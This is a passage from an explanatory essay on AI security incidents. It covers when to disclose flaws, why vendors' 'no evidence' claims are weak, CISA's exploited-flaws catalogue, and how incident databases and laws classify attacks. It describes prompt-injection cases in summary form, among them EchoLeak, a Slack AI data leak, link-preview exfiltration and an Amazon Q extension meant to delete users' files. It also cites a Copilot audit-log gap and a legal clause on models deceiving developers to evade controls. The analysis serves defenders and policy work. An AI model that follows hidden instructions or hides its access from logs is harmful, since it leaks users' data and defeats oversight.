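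It can also be unclear which vendor has the flaw. Many messaging apps automatically fetch a linked page to show a preview. If hidden instructions make an AI agent write a link with private data in the address, the preview can send the data out without a click. Either maker can then blame the other, since the agent wrote the link and the app opened it. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports that PromptArmor puts most of the responsibility on the messaging platforms, which it thinks should let developers turn off previews for AI-written messages. Each agent's developer would still have to use that setting, so telling only the platforms wouldn't be enough.

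### Comparing the expected harm

The choice between publishing and waiting depends on how much harm each is likely to cause. Suppose one unit of harm is the damage done by one attacker using the flaw for one day, with every customer exposed. If the finder waits, the expected harm is roughly

*a* × *W*

where *W* is the number of days until the fix and *a* is the average number of attackers using the flaw during that time. This is usually a small fraction, because probably nobody has found it. If the finder publishes now, the expected harm is

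*n* × (1 − *s*) × *F*

where *n* is the number of attackers who use the flaw after publication, *s* is the share of customers who protect themselves because of the warning, and *F* is the number of days until the fix once the flaw is public.

This example is somewhat like EchoLeak, but the numbers are invented. The vendor needs 120 days to fix the flaw, and the average number of attackers over that time is 0.05, so waiting causes 120 × 0.05, or 6 units of harm. If the flaw is published, three attackers use it, a fifth of customers protect themselves, and the vendor rushes out a fix in 30 days. That causes 3 × 0.8 × 30, or 72 units of harm. Publishing would be better only if it led to a fix in less than two and a half days.

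Suppose instead that the vendor has rejected the report, as Slack did, and would leave the flaw open for a year unless the finder published. The average number of attackers over that year might be 0.1, so the total for waiting is 36.5 units. With the other numbers unchanged, publishing is better if the vendor fixes the flaw within about 15 days of publication. Slack took one day at most. The two cases differ mainly in what the vendor would have done if the finder had stayed quiet.

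The hardest number to estimate is *a*, because it depends on whether attackers have found the flaw independently. Researchers do make overlapping discoveries. PromptArmor and Varonis both found ways to steal data through Rovo. Anthropic refused to pay Paul, saying it had already found his loophole internally. In November 2025, Willison noted that PromptArmor and two other researchers had reported related flaws in Antigravity, a Google programming tool, within about a week of one another. But these examples don't show how often researchers rediscover a flaw, let alone how often criminals do, because some of the researchers found different routes and people are less likely to write about a flaw that nobody else found.

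The number of customers who can protect themselves depends on the attack. A company might have been able to block SearchLeak links before the fix, because the links contained unusually long prompts that a filter could detect. Filtering EchoLeak emails would have been much harder, since Aim wrote them to look like ordinary office messages. The finder can also reduce *n* by holding back the working instructions at first, although even a general warning gives attackers a hint.

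This calculation is limited because it treats each report separately. If finders always wait when waiting looks safer, vendors learn that they can take eight months over a repair. A fixed deadline will sometimes lead to publication that does more harm than good, but it may also make vendors fix many other flaws sooner. Project Zero's record suggests that fixed deadlines can work, although it comes mostly from ordinary software.

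For a hosted assistant, a finder could reasonably set a firm date for a public warning and a later one for the technical details. Customers would learn that they were at risk, and the vendor would have a little longer to protect those who kept using the product. The warning alone might put less pressure on the vendor than full publication, but few companies would want customers to hear about an unfixed flaw that lets the assistant leak email.

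## How anyone knows whether a flaw was exploited

Anyone deciding whether to publish a flaw has to guess whether attackers already know about it. Even after the vendor has fixed the flaw, often nobody can establish whether anyone exploited it, because the records that would show this are missing or belong to the company that sold the product.

### Who holds the evidence

Suppose Maria's employer reads about EchoLeak in June 2025 and wants to know whether anyone stole her files that spring. The most direct evidence would be a log, a record that a computer keeps of what it did. A company that runs a program on its own machines usually has the logs, though an attacker who takes over a machine can change them. Help Net Security's *CISA flags exploited flaws in Palo Alto, Cisco and Ahsay products* (2026) reports that Cisco gave this warning about an email gateway under attack in October 2026 and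 told administrators to check network and firewall logs kept outside the device for unexpected uploads.

The attackers' equipment can also provide evidence. The same month, the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks listed three internet addresses tied to attacks on its products, and customers could search their own records for those addresses. This search misses any attacker who used only other addresses.

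Investigators sometimes learn more about an attack than the target's logs record. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attacker who had an AI agent try to break into exposed servers. The agent failed in an attempt on Langflow, a program for building AI agents, and then researched other flaws to use. The target's logs would show the failed attempt but not the research, so the investigators had probably seen some of the attacker's own files.

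Victims can report a theft only if they notice it, and sometimes a security company notices first. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that Volexity discovered attacks on Ivanti's remote-access appliances and told Ivanti. Ivanti's own checking tool missed the attackers' activity, so another security company, Rapid7, warned that a clean result "does not rule out compromise".

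For a hosted assistant, the vendor holds most of the evidence. Maria's employer had her mailbox, an audit log supplied by Microsoft and its own network records. The network records would have been little help in detecting EchoLeak, because the data left through Teams and would have appeared as ordinary traffic to Microsoft. Only Microsoft could check what Copilot had retrieved and which addresses Teams had fetched, provided it had kept those records. The Slack AI attack would have left more evidence with the customer, because the victim's click took the browser straight to the attacker's website.

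Outsiders can't easily check the vendor's answer. Any researcher can install Langflow on a *honeypot*, a decoy machine meant to attract attackers, and watch for attacks, but nobody outside Microsoft can do this with Copilot's servers. A customer can leave a fake password in a mailbox and see whether anyone tries it, but this detects only attacks on that customer.

The vendor also has a reason not to find a victim, because it may then have to notify customers, answer regulators and face lawsuits. It can avoid finding one without lying, by searching one month of records instead of six or by looking only for the exact email that the researchers sent. It also has some reason to search thoroughly, because it will look much worse if it denies an attack and a victim later turns up. Some gaps in the records have legitimate causes. Slack doesn't store search answers, which protects customers' privacy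 but also removes what an investigator would most want to read.

### What "no evidence" is worth

BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Microsoft had no evidence of real-world exploitation of EchoLeak, "so this flaw impacted no customers". A Microsoft spokesperson had said much the same thing, and the conclusion may well be true. But it follows from the lack of evidence only if an attack would have left a trace and somebody would have found it, because a company that never searched would also have no evidence.

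A little arithmetic shows how much the search matters. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that an attacker exploited the flaw. Let *d* be the chance that exploitation would leave a trace that somebody detects. If nobody finds a trace, the chance that exploitation happened anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

In these invented examples, attackers exploited 100 of 1,000 flaws, so *p* = 0.1. If *d* = 0.5, investigators detect 50 of those cases and miss 50. Attackers therefore exploited 50 of the 950 flaws with no detected trace, or 5.3%. If *d* = 0.9, investigators miss only 10 cases, and the share falls to 10 in 910, or 1.1%. If *d* = 0, the share stays at 10%. The formula assumes that investigators never mistake innocent activity for an attack.

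A high *d* is hard to achieve because several things have to go right. If there is an 80% chance that the system recorded the attack, a 90% chance that the record still exists and a 70% chance that an analyst recognises it, then *d* is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5. For the public, *d* must also include the chance that whoever finds a trace discloses it. If a vendor has a 90% chance of detecting an attack but would disclose only 80% of those it found, *d* drops to 0.72 and the remaining chance that the flaw was exploited rises from 1.1% to 3.0%.

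The chance of detection also depends on the number of victims. If each theft has a 10% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of 20 is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A vendor's failure to find evidence is therefore stronger evidence against a large campaign than against a single theft from a law firm. This calculation assumes that the chances of detection are independent. They aren't if the log omits the crucial event for every customer, in which case 20 thefts are as hard to detect as one.

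### The Copilot audit-log flaw

Microsoft 365's audit log had a gap of this kind in 2025. Administrators use the log to see who opened which files. Normally, when an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log records that Copilot opened it on that employee's behalf. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, published by the security-training company Pistachio, describes how the company's chief technology officer, Zack Korman, asked Copilot to summarise a file without including a link to it in the summary. Copilot did so, but the log didn't show that Copilot had opened the file.

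An employee about to join a competitor could have read customer contracts this way without leaving the usual record. Korman wrote that the method worked on any file, including those the user had never opened through Copilot. Log entries also went missing by accident, which Korman noticed on 4 July 2025 while trying to generate entries to test a feature of his company's product. Other companies' logs were therefore probably incomplete even where nobody was trying to hide anything. A flaw can affect customers even if no attacker has exploited it, which is another reason to treat "not exploited" and "no customer affected" as separate claims.

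Korman reported the flaw immediately. Microsoft changed Copilot's behaviour within a week, while the report was still marked as one that staff were trying to reproduce. It completed the fix on 17 August. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the flaw a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft had known about it for months.

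Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but didn't assign a CVE identifier. It first told Korman this was because customers had nothing to install. After he objected, it said the rating was below "critical". He conceded that this was a valid reason under Microsoft's policy, although he disagreed with the policy. On 14 August, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

Customers needed to know that old audit log entries might be missing, even though they didn't need a patch. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that a former employee misused Copilot in this way, then searches the log and finds nothing. If it trusts the log and assumes *d* is 0.9, it will lower its estimate to 1.1%. But if the flaw has reduced *d* to 0.05, the correct figure is 9.5%, barely lower than before the search. These figures are also invented, and Microsoft may have had other records that would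 have shown the access.

If Bargury's date is right, this flaw existed throughout the months when Microsoft was fixing EchoLeak. That is a reason to ask which records Microsoft searched before it answered "No" to whether anyone had exploited EchoLeak. Korman tested requests typed by a user, not instructions hidden in an email, so the tests don't prove that an EchoLeak attack would have been missing from the audit log.

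Microsoft had another logging problem soon afterwards. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, failed to log some administrative changes, including changes to an agent's sharing and authentication settings. Datadog reported this on 2 September 2025, and Microsoft fixed it by 5 October. Logging later became inconsistent for two of the four affected event types, and the problem remained in March 2026. Customers therefore can't assume that a log is complete just because the vendor has fixed it once.

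### CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws

The US agency CISA publishes the main official list of flaws that attackers have used, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. It started in November 2021 with 311 flaws and had 1,484 by December 2025, according to UZCERT's *CISA KEV catalog expands*. US federal civilian agencies must fix listed flaws by set deadlines, which in some recent cases were three days away.

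CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw. It must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and a clear remedy, such as an update. Published attack code, security research, and scanning for vulnerable machines are not enough. Aim's EchoLeak demonstration and PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI would not have qualified.

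But failed attacks do count if the attacker was really trying to get in. CISA includes attempts on machines that turn out not to be vulnerable, and attacks on honeypots. In the hotel, a thief who tried a bank card on a latch the locksmith had already replaced would count. So a listing is good evidence that attackers are using a flaw, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost anything.

CISA can list a flaw as exploited before the vendor does, but its evidence is often private, so outsiders usually have to trust its judgment. SecurityWeek reports that the evidence comes from security vendors, researchers and partners, and from CISA's own daily searches of public sources. In April 2026, CISA listed a flaw in a Cisco network-management product that Cisco hadn't yet described as exploited, according to Help Net Security's *CISA flags another Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Manager bug as exploited (CVE-2026-20133)*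 (2026). The same batch included a flaw in Kentico Xperience, a website-building product, that had no public reports of exploitation.

The date of a listing can also be misleading. That April batch included a flaw in the printer-management program PaperCut that a criminal group had been exploiting since early 2023. Anyone counting listings by month would have recorded a three-year-old attack as new.

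*CISA KEV Gaps*, a page from the independent tracker Exploit Intel, showed that CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog held 1,583 of 346,361 CVEs in June 2026, or about 0.46%. The tracker also counted 53,621 flaws with exploits available, about 15% of the total. Far more flaws therefore have an available exploit than CISA lists as exploited.

The 0.46% covers only known exploitation, so it isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw. The tracker counted 4,857 flaws as exploited in the wild, three times as many as CISA, and even that total leaves out attacks nobody detected. In the earlier notation, these shares are closer to *pd* than to *p*. If observers detect exploitation of only half the flaws that attackers use, the true share is twice the reported one. The average also includes thousands of obscure programs, while a flaw in an assistant that reads the email of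 large companies is a much more attractive target.

0dayNews' *Free KEV & CVE API* showed 44 additions to CISA's KEV catalogue in the 30 days before 3 December 2026. It also listed 1,832 known exploited flaws on that date, but that total may include some that are not in CISA's catalogue.

### AI products in the catalogue

By late November 2026, CISA had listed flaws in at least six products that people use to build or run AI systems.

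| Product | Use | Added to KEV |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Building AI agents | May 2025, March 2026 and August 2026 |
| n8n | Automating workflows, including ones with AI models | March 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Connecting programs to many different language models | June and September 2026 |
| Ray | Spreading AI workloads across machines | August 2026 |
| MLflow | Managing machine-learning projects | August 2026 |
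| MONAI Label | Labelling medical images | November 2026 |

The newest entry is the MONAI Label flaw, which lets an attacker run programs remotely and was added by CISA on 23 November, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan* (2026). The list could be longer, depending on what counts as an AI product. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) includes Kestra, another workflow tool, and Starlette, a general-purpose web framework that LiteLLM uses. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* also names GPUStack, which manages the processors that run AI models, and Marimo, a programming notebook. That tracker adds exploited flaws from other sources, so CISA may not have listed these two.

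CISA often confirms an attack without revealing much about it. No details of the attacks on n8n were public when The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Actively Exploited n8n RCE Bug as 24,700 Instances Remain Exposed* (2026) appeared. The 24,700 in the headline is the number of unpatched copies that were reachable from the internet, not the number that attackers entered.

Details were also missing for the LiteLLM flaw listed in June. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that anyone with a valid key, even a low-privilege one, could run commands on the machine hosting LiteLLM. Researchers at Horizon3.ai then showed that a Starlette flaw removed the need for a key. As of June, nobody had confirmed that attackers were combining the two flaws.

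The Ray flaw could let an attacker into a developer's machine when the developer visited a malicious website in Firefox or Safari. It had been public since November 2025, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*. The listing described in The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* came nine months later. The listing date doesn't show when in those nine months the attacks began, or whether they began earlier.

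All six products in the table are programs that organisations can install and run themselves. The flaws described here are fairly conventional, such as failing to check a user's permissions or accepting a command from a stranger. None depends on a language model following instructions hidden in a document. This may be because attackers find it easier and more profitable to break into servers than to email hidden instructions to an AI office assistant.

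But an assistant's absence from KEV is weak evidence that nobody has attacked it, because the catalogue would probably look similar even if attacks on hosted assistants were common. Security companies can watch for attacks on Langflow, while only the vendor can see most attacks on a hosted assistant. Many flaws in hosted assistants have no CVE identifier, and customers may have nothing to do once the vendor repairs its servers. CISA also describes exploitation as running malicious code, which doesn't clearly cover sending Copilot a written request for a password. The catalogue doesn't exclude cloud services altogether, since CISA's instructions for listed flaws refer to separate guidance for them.

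### Thefts from Langflow, LiteLLM and MLflow users

The best-documented of these attacks followed a researcher's discovery. CVEFeed's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV)* records that CISA listed an earlier Langflow flaw on 5 May 2025. The researcher Aviral Srivastava found the same kind of weakness elsewhere in the program while studying the maintainers' fix. The resulting security notice became widely visible on 17 March 2026.

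Attackers began trying to exploit the new flaw within 20 hours, according to the security company Sysdig, quoted in Help Net Security's *CISA sounds alarm on Langflow RCE, Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026). Nobody had published attack code, but the notice was detailed enough for attackers to write their own. They stole keys and credentials that gave access to connected databases.

In the quoted account, Sysdig doesn't say whose keys these were or whether the machines were honeypots. The account is strong evidence of exploitation but, without those details, much weaker evidence of harm. It also shows how little time customers may have after a notice if they have to install the fix themselves.

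The LiteLLM case began with an attack, not a researcher's report. On 19 March 2026, a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, and used it to distribute software that steals credentials. This probably gave attackers the access to publish malicious versions under LiteLLM's trusted name on the Python Package Index, where programmers download ready-made code.

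According to Help Net Security, no researcher had reported a flaw before the attack. The CVE identifier for the Trivy compromise came afterwards, to help security teams track the damage. LiteLLM's maker stopped publishing new versions and hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. Researchers at Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments they monitor. This figure measures only the attack's possible reach, because an organisation could have LiteLLM without ever downloading a malicious version.

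*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing credentials and other secrets through MLflow in August. The flaw let them make an exposed MLflow server send requests to other systems that they couldn't reach directly. *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they didn't need to log in. Version 3.15.0 was not affected, but that doesn't show whether a researcher or an attacker found the flaw first.

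None of these thefts has a reliable figure for the loss. A stolen key may do no harm if its owner replaces it that afternoon, or it may let someone copy a customer database three months later. By then, investigators may not be able to tell which of several leaks the key came from, and the company may report the database theft without mentioning an AI product.

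## Rules that separate a demonstration from an incident

Organisations that keep public records of AI harm receive reports like Dana's, in which an attack works but harms nobody. Each has its own rules for classifying them. The rules are mostly consistent for a researcher who attacks her own account, but they differ on failed attacks against real targets and work rather poorly for tests that get out of control.

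### Incidents and issues

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020 as a collection of harms and near harms involving AI. Two years later its editors had a backlog of reports that warned of a risk but described no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) added a second category for these reports. It defines an *incident* as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" and the new category, an *issue*, as an alleged harm by an AI system "that has yet to occur or be detected".

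One of their examples was a news story about how slight changes to street signs can fool machine-learning software, with a picture of a stop sign that someone had written on. They ruled that this was not an incident because "The vulnerability has yet to be exploited." If someone altered a stop sign at a real junction and a self-driving car failed to stop and hit a cyclist, that would be an incident.

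McGregor and colleagues write in their workshop paper that they took the idea from the CVE list. Security people treat a known weakness in web-server software separately from a particular server that has exposed private data, and they shouldn't need an example of exposure before fixing the weakness. An issue is therefore a warning to act on, and filing a demonstration as one doesn't dismiss it. The issue category might also encourage companies to come forward. If a country fined companies for hiding incidents, a company could report a problem promptly and leave the classification for later.

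Demonstrations are harder to separate from incidents when people disagree about what counts as harm. By 2022 the database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors hadn't recorded an incident because they were waiting for a known case in which the system misidentified a Palestinian. But McGregor and colleagues acknowledged that one could also treat the system's existence as a harm to privacy.

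People could make a similar argument about software flaws, but if editors accepted it, every serious flaw in a popular product would become an incident on the day the product went on sale, and incidents would no longer be distinct from demonstrations. Maria's employer, for example, might say that leaving its mail open to strangers for months was a harm even if no one took anything. That view has some merit, since the company would have paid to avoid the risk.

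The words "or be detected" mean that an issue is a flaw with no *known* victim, which matters a good deal for hosted assistants. If an attacker used a flaw last spring and nobody noticed, editors following their rules would still file it as an issue.

### The five-question test

The database's current rules date from 1 October 2026. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask five questions about a report:

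1. Did a specific event, or a traceable series of events, take place?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Did anyone or anything suffer harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

Dana can say what happened in her test and when. An AI system was involved, the leak would not have happened without it, and she has a screen recording. Her report fails only the fourth question, because the password was fake and the inbox was hers.

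Atherton and McGregor also list types of report that editors should normally keep out of the incident collection, including "proof-of-concept security demonstrations without exploitation-related harm or credible external near harm". An editor can still record an incident if such a report documents one. For example, if Dana had tested the attack on a shared mailbox and a colleague's real password had turned up in her server log, an editor could record an incident because her demonstration had accidentally disclosed somebody's secret.

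The bar for an incident is otherwise low. Editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. The harm can be slight, such as an unjustified account suspension or a court filing that someone later had to correct. The theft of a key would probably qualify even if its owner replaced it the same afternoon, because the guide counts actual unauthorised access and disclosure.

The third question excludes some events that a reader might expect to find. Atherton and McGregor place outside the database's scope an example in which a company's AI programme exposed employee data because of a conventional access-control problem, since AI was the programme's purpose but did not cause the exposure. The attacks on Langflow and MLflow also relied mostly on conventional flaws, so an editor could reasonably exclude them even where the attackers stole real credentials.

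The incident collection therefore excludes both EchoLeak and the MLflow thefts. EchoLeak exploited a language model, but nobody is known to have been harmed. In the MLflow thefts, attackers did take secrets, but through a web-server weakness that had little to do with AI. The rule makes sense for a database about harm that AI systems cause, but it makes the database a poor source for counting attacks on AI products.

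### Whether a repaired flaw counts as near harm

Vendors and finders sometimes say that a repair prevented harm. If so, every flaw patched after a researcher's report might seem to be a near miss that the database should list as an incident.

Under the guide, near harm requires a chain of events that "could readily have produced harm" and an external factor that prevented it. That factor must be independent of the system, so a safeguard working as designed doesn't count. Atherton and McGregor's example is a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot had detected the problem and shut itself down, editors would not usually record near harm. They would record near harm when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to someone using a cloned voice.

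Dana's report fails the first part of this test because no harmful chain was under way. Nobody had sent a malicious email to a real employee. Dana had started the only chain herself, and it ended with a made-up password in her own log. The vendor's repair of the flaw might pass the second part, since she is independent of the product and the vendor acted because she told it to.

A patched flaw is not a near miss just because an attacker would probably have found it eventually. The repair may have prevented a later attack, which is a good reason to thank Dana, but it did not interrupt one. If a likely future attack were enough, nearly every patched flaw would be a near miss, including most of the 100,000 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck counted in 2026, and the category would no longer distinguish the occasions when a particular person was close to being harmed.

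The answer changes if an attacker has already acted. Suppose a criminal sends Maria an email with hidden instructions on Monday, the vendor repairs the flaw on Tuesday, and Maria had planned to ask her assistant about parental leave on Wednesday. This looks like near harm, because the chain of events had begun, it had a real target, and something outside it intervened. If the assistant's own filter had removed the email on Monday, the case would look more like the robot that shut itself down. If the criminal had only been checking whether the product had the flaw, an editor would probably treat the email as a blocked probe, and the guide warns against counting blocked probes automatically.

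MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a real case of this sort. On 13 July 2025, someone used a poorly restricted access token to insert malicious code into an extension for Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. The code was meant to start an AI agent with instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the extension with this code on 17 July. According to Amazon, a syntax error prevented the code from running, and the company had withdrawn that version by 25 July.

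This is a strong candidate for near harm. Customers received the code but escaped harm because the attacker had made a mistake. Under the guide's passage on security, an attempted attack can qualify when an external intervention, "failed step, or independent circumstance" prevents the outcome.

That wording is a little broader than the guide's general definition, which matters for prompt injection. Suppose Maria's assistant reads the criminal's email and happens to ignore the instructions, although it would have followed them on another attempt. The security passage seems to cover this event because a step failed, but the general definition seems to exclude it because nothing outside the system intervened. An editor could defend either answer, but it is probably better to count the event, because luck saved Maria, just as it would have if a syntax error had stopped the attack.

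A failed attack can count as an incident, but only if the target was real. An attack on a researcher's decoy machine could put a flaw in CISA's catalogue, but the AI Incident Database would have no one to list as harmed or nearly harmed.

Editors will seldom hear about a failed injection against a hosted assistant, because usually only the vendor can detect it. Amazon Q's near miss is well documented partly because the malicious code was in a public repository.

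### Hazards and near misses at the OECD

The OECD also has two categories, but it puts the boundary in a different place. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to:

- people's health;
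- the running of critical infrastructure;
- human rights, or legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- property, the environment or whole communities.

An AI *hazard* is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms. A flaw in a widely used assistant fits this definition, since a "circumstance" can include a weakness that nobody has exploited. Dana's finding is a hazard until the vendor repairs it.

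Perset and Aranda also class near misses as hazards, because a near miss could have led to an incident but did not. The OECD would therefore count the Amazon Q case as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database would probably count it as an incident, although nobody disputes what happened. Like the database, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have harmed someone as incidents, along with those that did. It uses "issue" for a condition in the system that makes such an event possible.

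Both choices are reasonable. The OECD's boundary is easier to apply, because an editor only has to decide whether harm occurred. But it puts a criminal's failed attack in the same category as Dana's test on her own inbox, even though only the attack shows that somebody is trying to hurt people. The AI Incident Database separates the two, but its editors have to judge how close an event came to causing harm.

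The word "plausibly" also covers a wide range of probabilities. It excludes attacks that could never work, but an attack with a 1% chance of hurting somebody and one with a 60% chance are both plausible. The OECD has a separate tier for serious hazards, but that tier depends on how severe the harm would be. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that risk depends on both probability and severity, and gives the example of a chemical plant that is more dangerous because many people live nearby. A list of hazards without estimates of either doesn't show how much risk there is.

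Data theft is also harder to classify under the OECD's list of harms than under the database's rules. Stealing employees' medical records would violate their rights. Stealing a company's trade secrets would count as harm to property, which the OECD says includes financial and reputational damage to organisations. But if an attacker copies an API key and the owner replaces the key before anyone uses it, it isn't clear which harm has occurred.

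Perset and Aranda deliberately left some of this open in their definitions so that each jurisdiction could decide which incidents and hazards to deal with. In the OECD's own monitor, language models initially classify news events as incidents or hazards, according to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

### Labels for tests

Some tests are still recorded as incidents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research centre, designed labels that can help identify these tests in the AI Incident Database. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and others then review their work.

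Four of the questions listed in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* are about whether the event was a test or demonstration. They differ by who ran the test (a developer, producer or researcher, or else a user) and by whether the conditions were controlled or operational, meaning roughly a laboratory or ordinary use. An annotator answers yes, no or maybe to each.

The instructions contain what look like copying mistakes. Annotators are supposed to answer yes to the question about developers' tests in operational conditions if the test took place in *controlled* conditions, but also to answer no if it did. The questions refer to researchers, while some of the definitions refer to journalists. Annotators can guess what the designers meant, but their guesses might differ.

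Dana's test would be hard to label even with the mistakes corrected. She is both a researcher and a user of the assistant. The conditions were operational because she attacked the live product that everyone else uses, but they were also controlled because she owned both accounts. EchoLeak has the same problem. It would help to ask separately whether the product was live and whether the target had agreed to the test. Dana and a criminal would both be attacking a live product, but only Dana would have the target's agreement.

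CSET's other labels are more useful for finding victims. One records whether tangible harm occurred, was imminent or was a more distant possibility. Another records whether a specific person or organisation that suffered it could in principle be identified. Someone counting only real losses could keep the entries where harm occurred to an identifiable victim, but would have to be careful with stolen data. The label defines tangible harm as loss, damage or injury, and a company still has its files after someone copies them.

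### Exercises and incidents in ATLAS

MITRE, the American non-profit behind ATLAS, labels each of its case studies "Exercise" or "Incident". Most cases are easy to place. When the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a PDF and got an Anthropic agent to run a command that would delete the user's files, MITRE labelled it an exercise. PromptArmor's attack on Slack AI has the same label in a third-party copy of the catalogue.

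An example of an incident is the theft of emails through a fake connector for Postmark, an email delivery service. An unknown person published a program that let AI agents send mail through Postmark and waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. The person then released a version that secretly copied every outgoing email to their own address.

The labels don't always show whether harm occurred. MITRE classes the Amazon Q case as an incident, although the code failed to run. It also uses the label for what Anthropic described as campaigns by three Chinese AI companies to copy Claude's abilities, using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries. Nobody broke into a customer's files in either case.

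Some exercises involved people who had not agreed to take part. In a January 2026 case that MITRE labels an exercise, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels that users of ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw, had left exposed on the internet. He could read passwords and keys for other services, and he got at least one assistant to run commands with full control of the software container it ran in.

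Judging by these cases, the label depends mainly on who acted and why. A researcher's attack is an exercise, and an attack by a criminal or a competitor is an incident. This suits MITRE's purpose, since people use ATLAS to learn which techniques work and which ones real adversaries have adopted. MITRE also grades individual techniques as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", which helps separate laboratory results from real attacks.

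But the researcher's motives don't matter when counting victims. The table compares how the three sets of rules treat the same events. The entries for the AI Incident Database and the OECD are based on their definitions, not on rulings by their editors.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher attacks her own account | Issue | Hazard | Exercise |
| Attacker's code reaches Amazon Q users but fails to run | Incident, as near harm | Hazard | Incident |
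| Researcher reads keys on strangers' ClawdBot panels | Probably an incident | Unclear | Exercise |
| Attacker copies Postmark users' emails | Incident, if AI helped to cause the theft | Incident | Incident |

### What companies must report by law

Laws that require companies to report AI problems cover a narrower range of events than the databases do. Wei and Heim suggest this is because few reporting systems both help people learn from failures and hold companies responsible for them, since people don't want to report their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A voluntary database can therefore collect reports of near misses, while a law with penalties has to specify fairly precisely when companies must report.

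When Wei and Heim wrote in July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI. China's rule, which dates from August 2023, requires companies to report illegal content, so a system's output can trigger a report even if no one was hurt.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, deals most directly with flaws. Manufacturers must report an "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning one that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has exploited in a system without the owner's permission. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the Act's preamble, flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory reporting. Anyone may report flaws and near misses voluntarily. Dana's demonstration would therefore not trigger the duty to report, but the vendor would have to report the same flaw once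 it had reliable evidence that a criminal had used it.

The EU's AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" by the harm that results, which must be a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A flaw that nobody has used can't meet this definition, however dangerous it is. Perset and Aranda wrote the OECD's definition of a serious incident to align with the version of the Act's definition that legislators were then considering.

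California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Its "critical safety incidents" mostly require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

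| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | Serious incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | First warning in 24 hours and fuller notice in 72; for an exploited flaw, a final report 14 days after a remedy is available | High-risk systems: usually 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure. General-purpose models: without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
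| Start date in the law as adopted | 11 September 2026 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models; later for high-risk systems | 1 January 2026 |

None of the three laws would require a vendor to report a demonstration that a researcher ran on their own account. If a criminal instead used a leak like Dana's to steal one company's contracts, SB 53 would almost certainly not apply, because nobody was injured and the damage would be far below $1 billion. The AI Act would apply only if its reporting duty covered that type of assistant or model and the loss were serious enough. The Cyber Resilience Act fits the theft best, but it mainly covers products that companies place on the market and the remote computing those products need, so it may not cover a service that runs entirely on the vendor's own servers.

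Reports under these laws therefore won't include every attack on AI assistants, or even every attack that companies detect.

### Tests that reach other people

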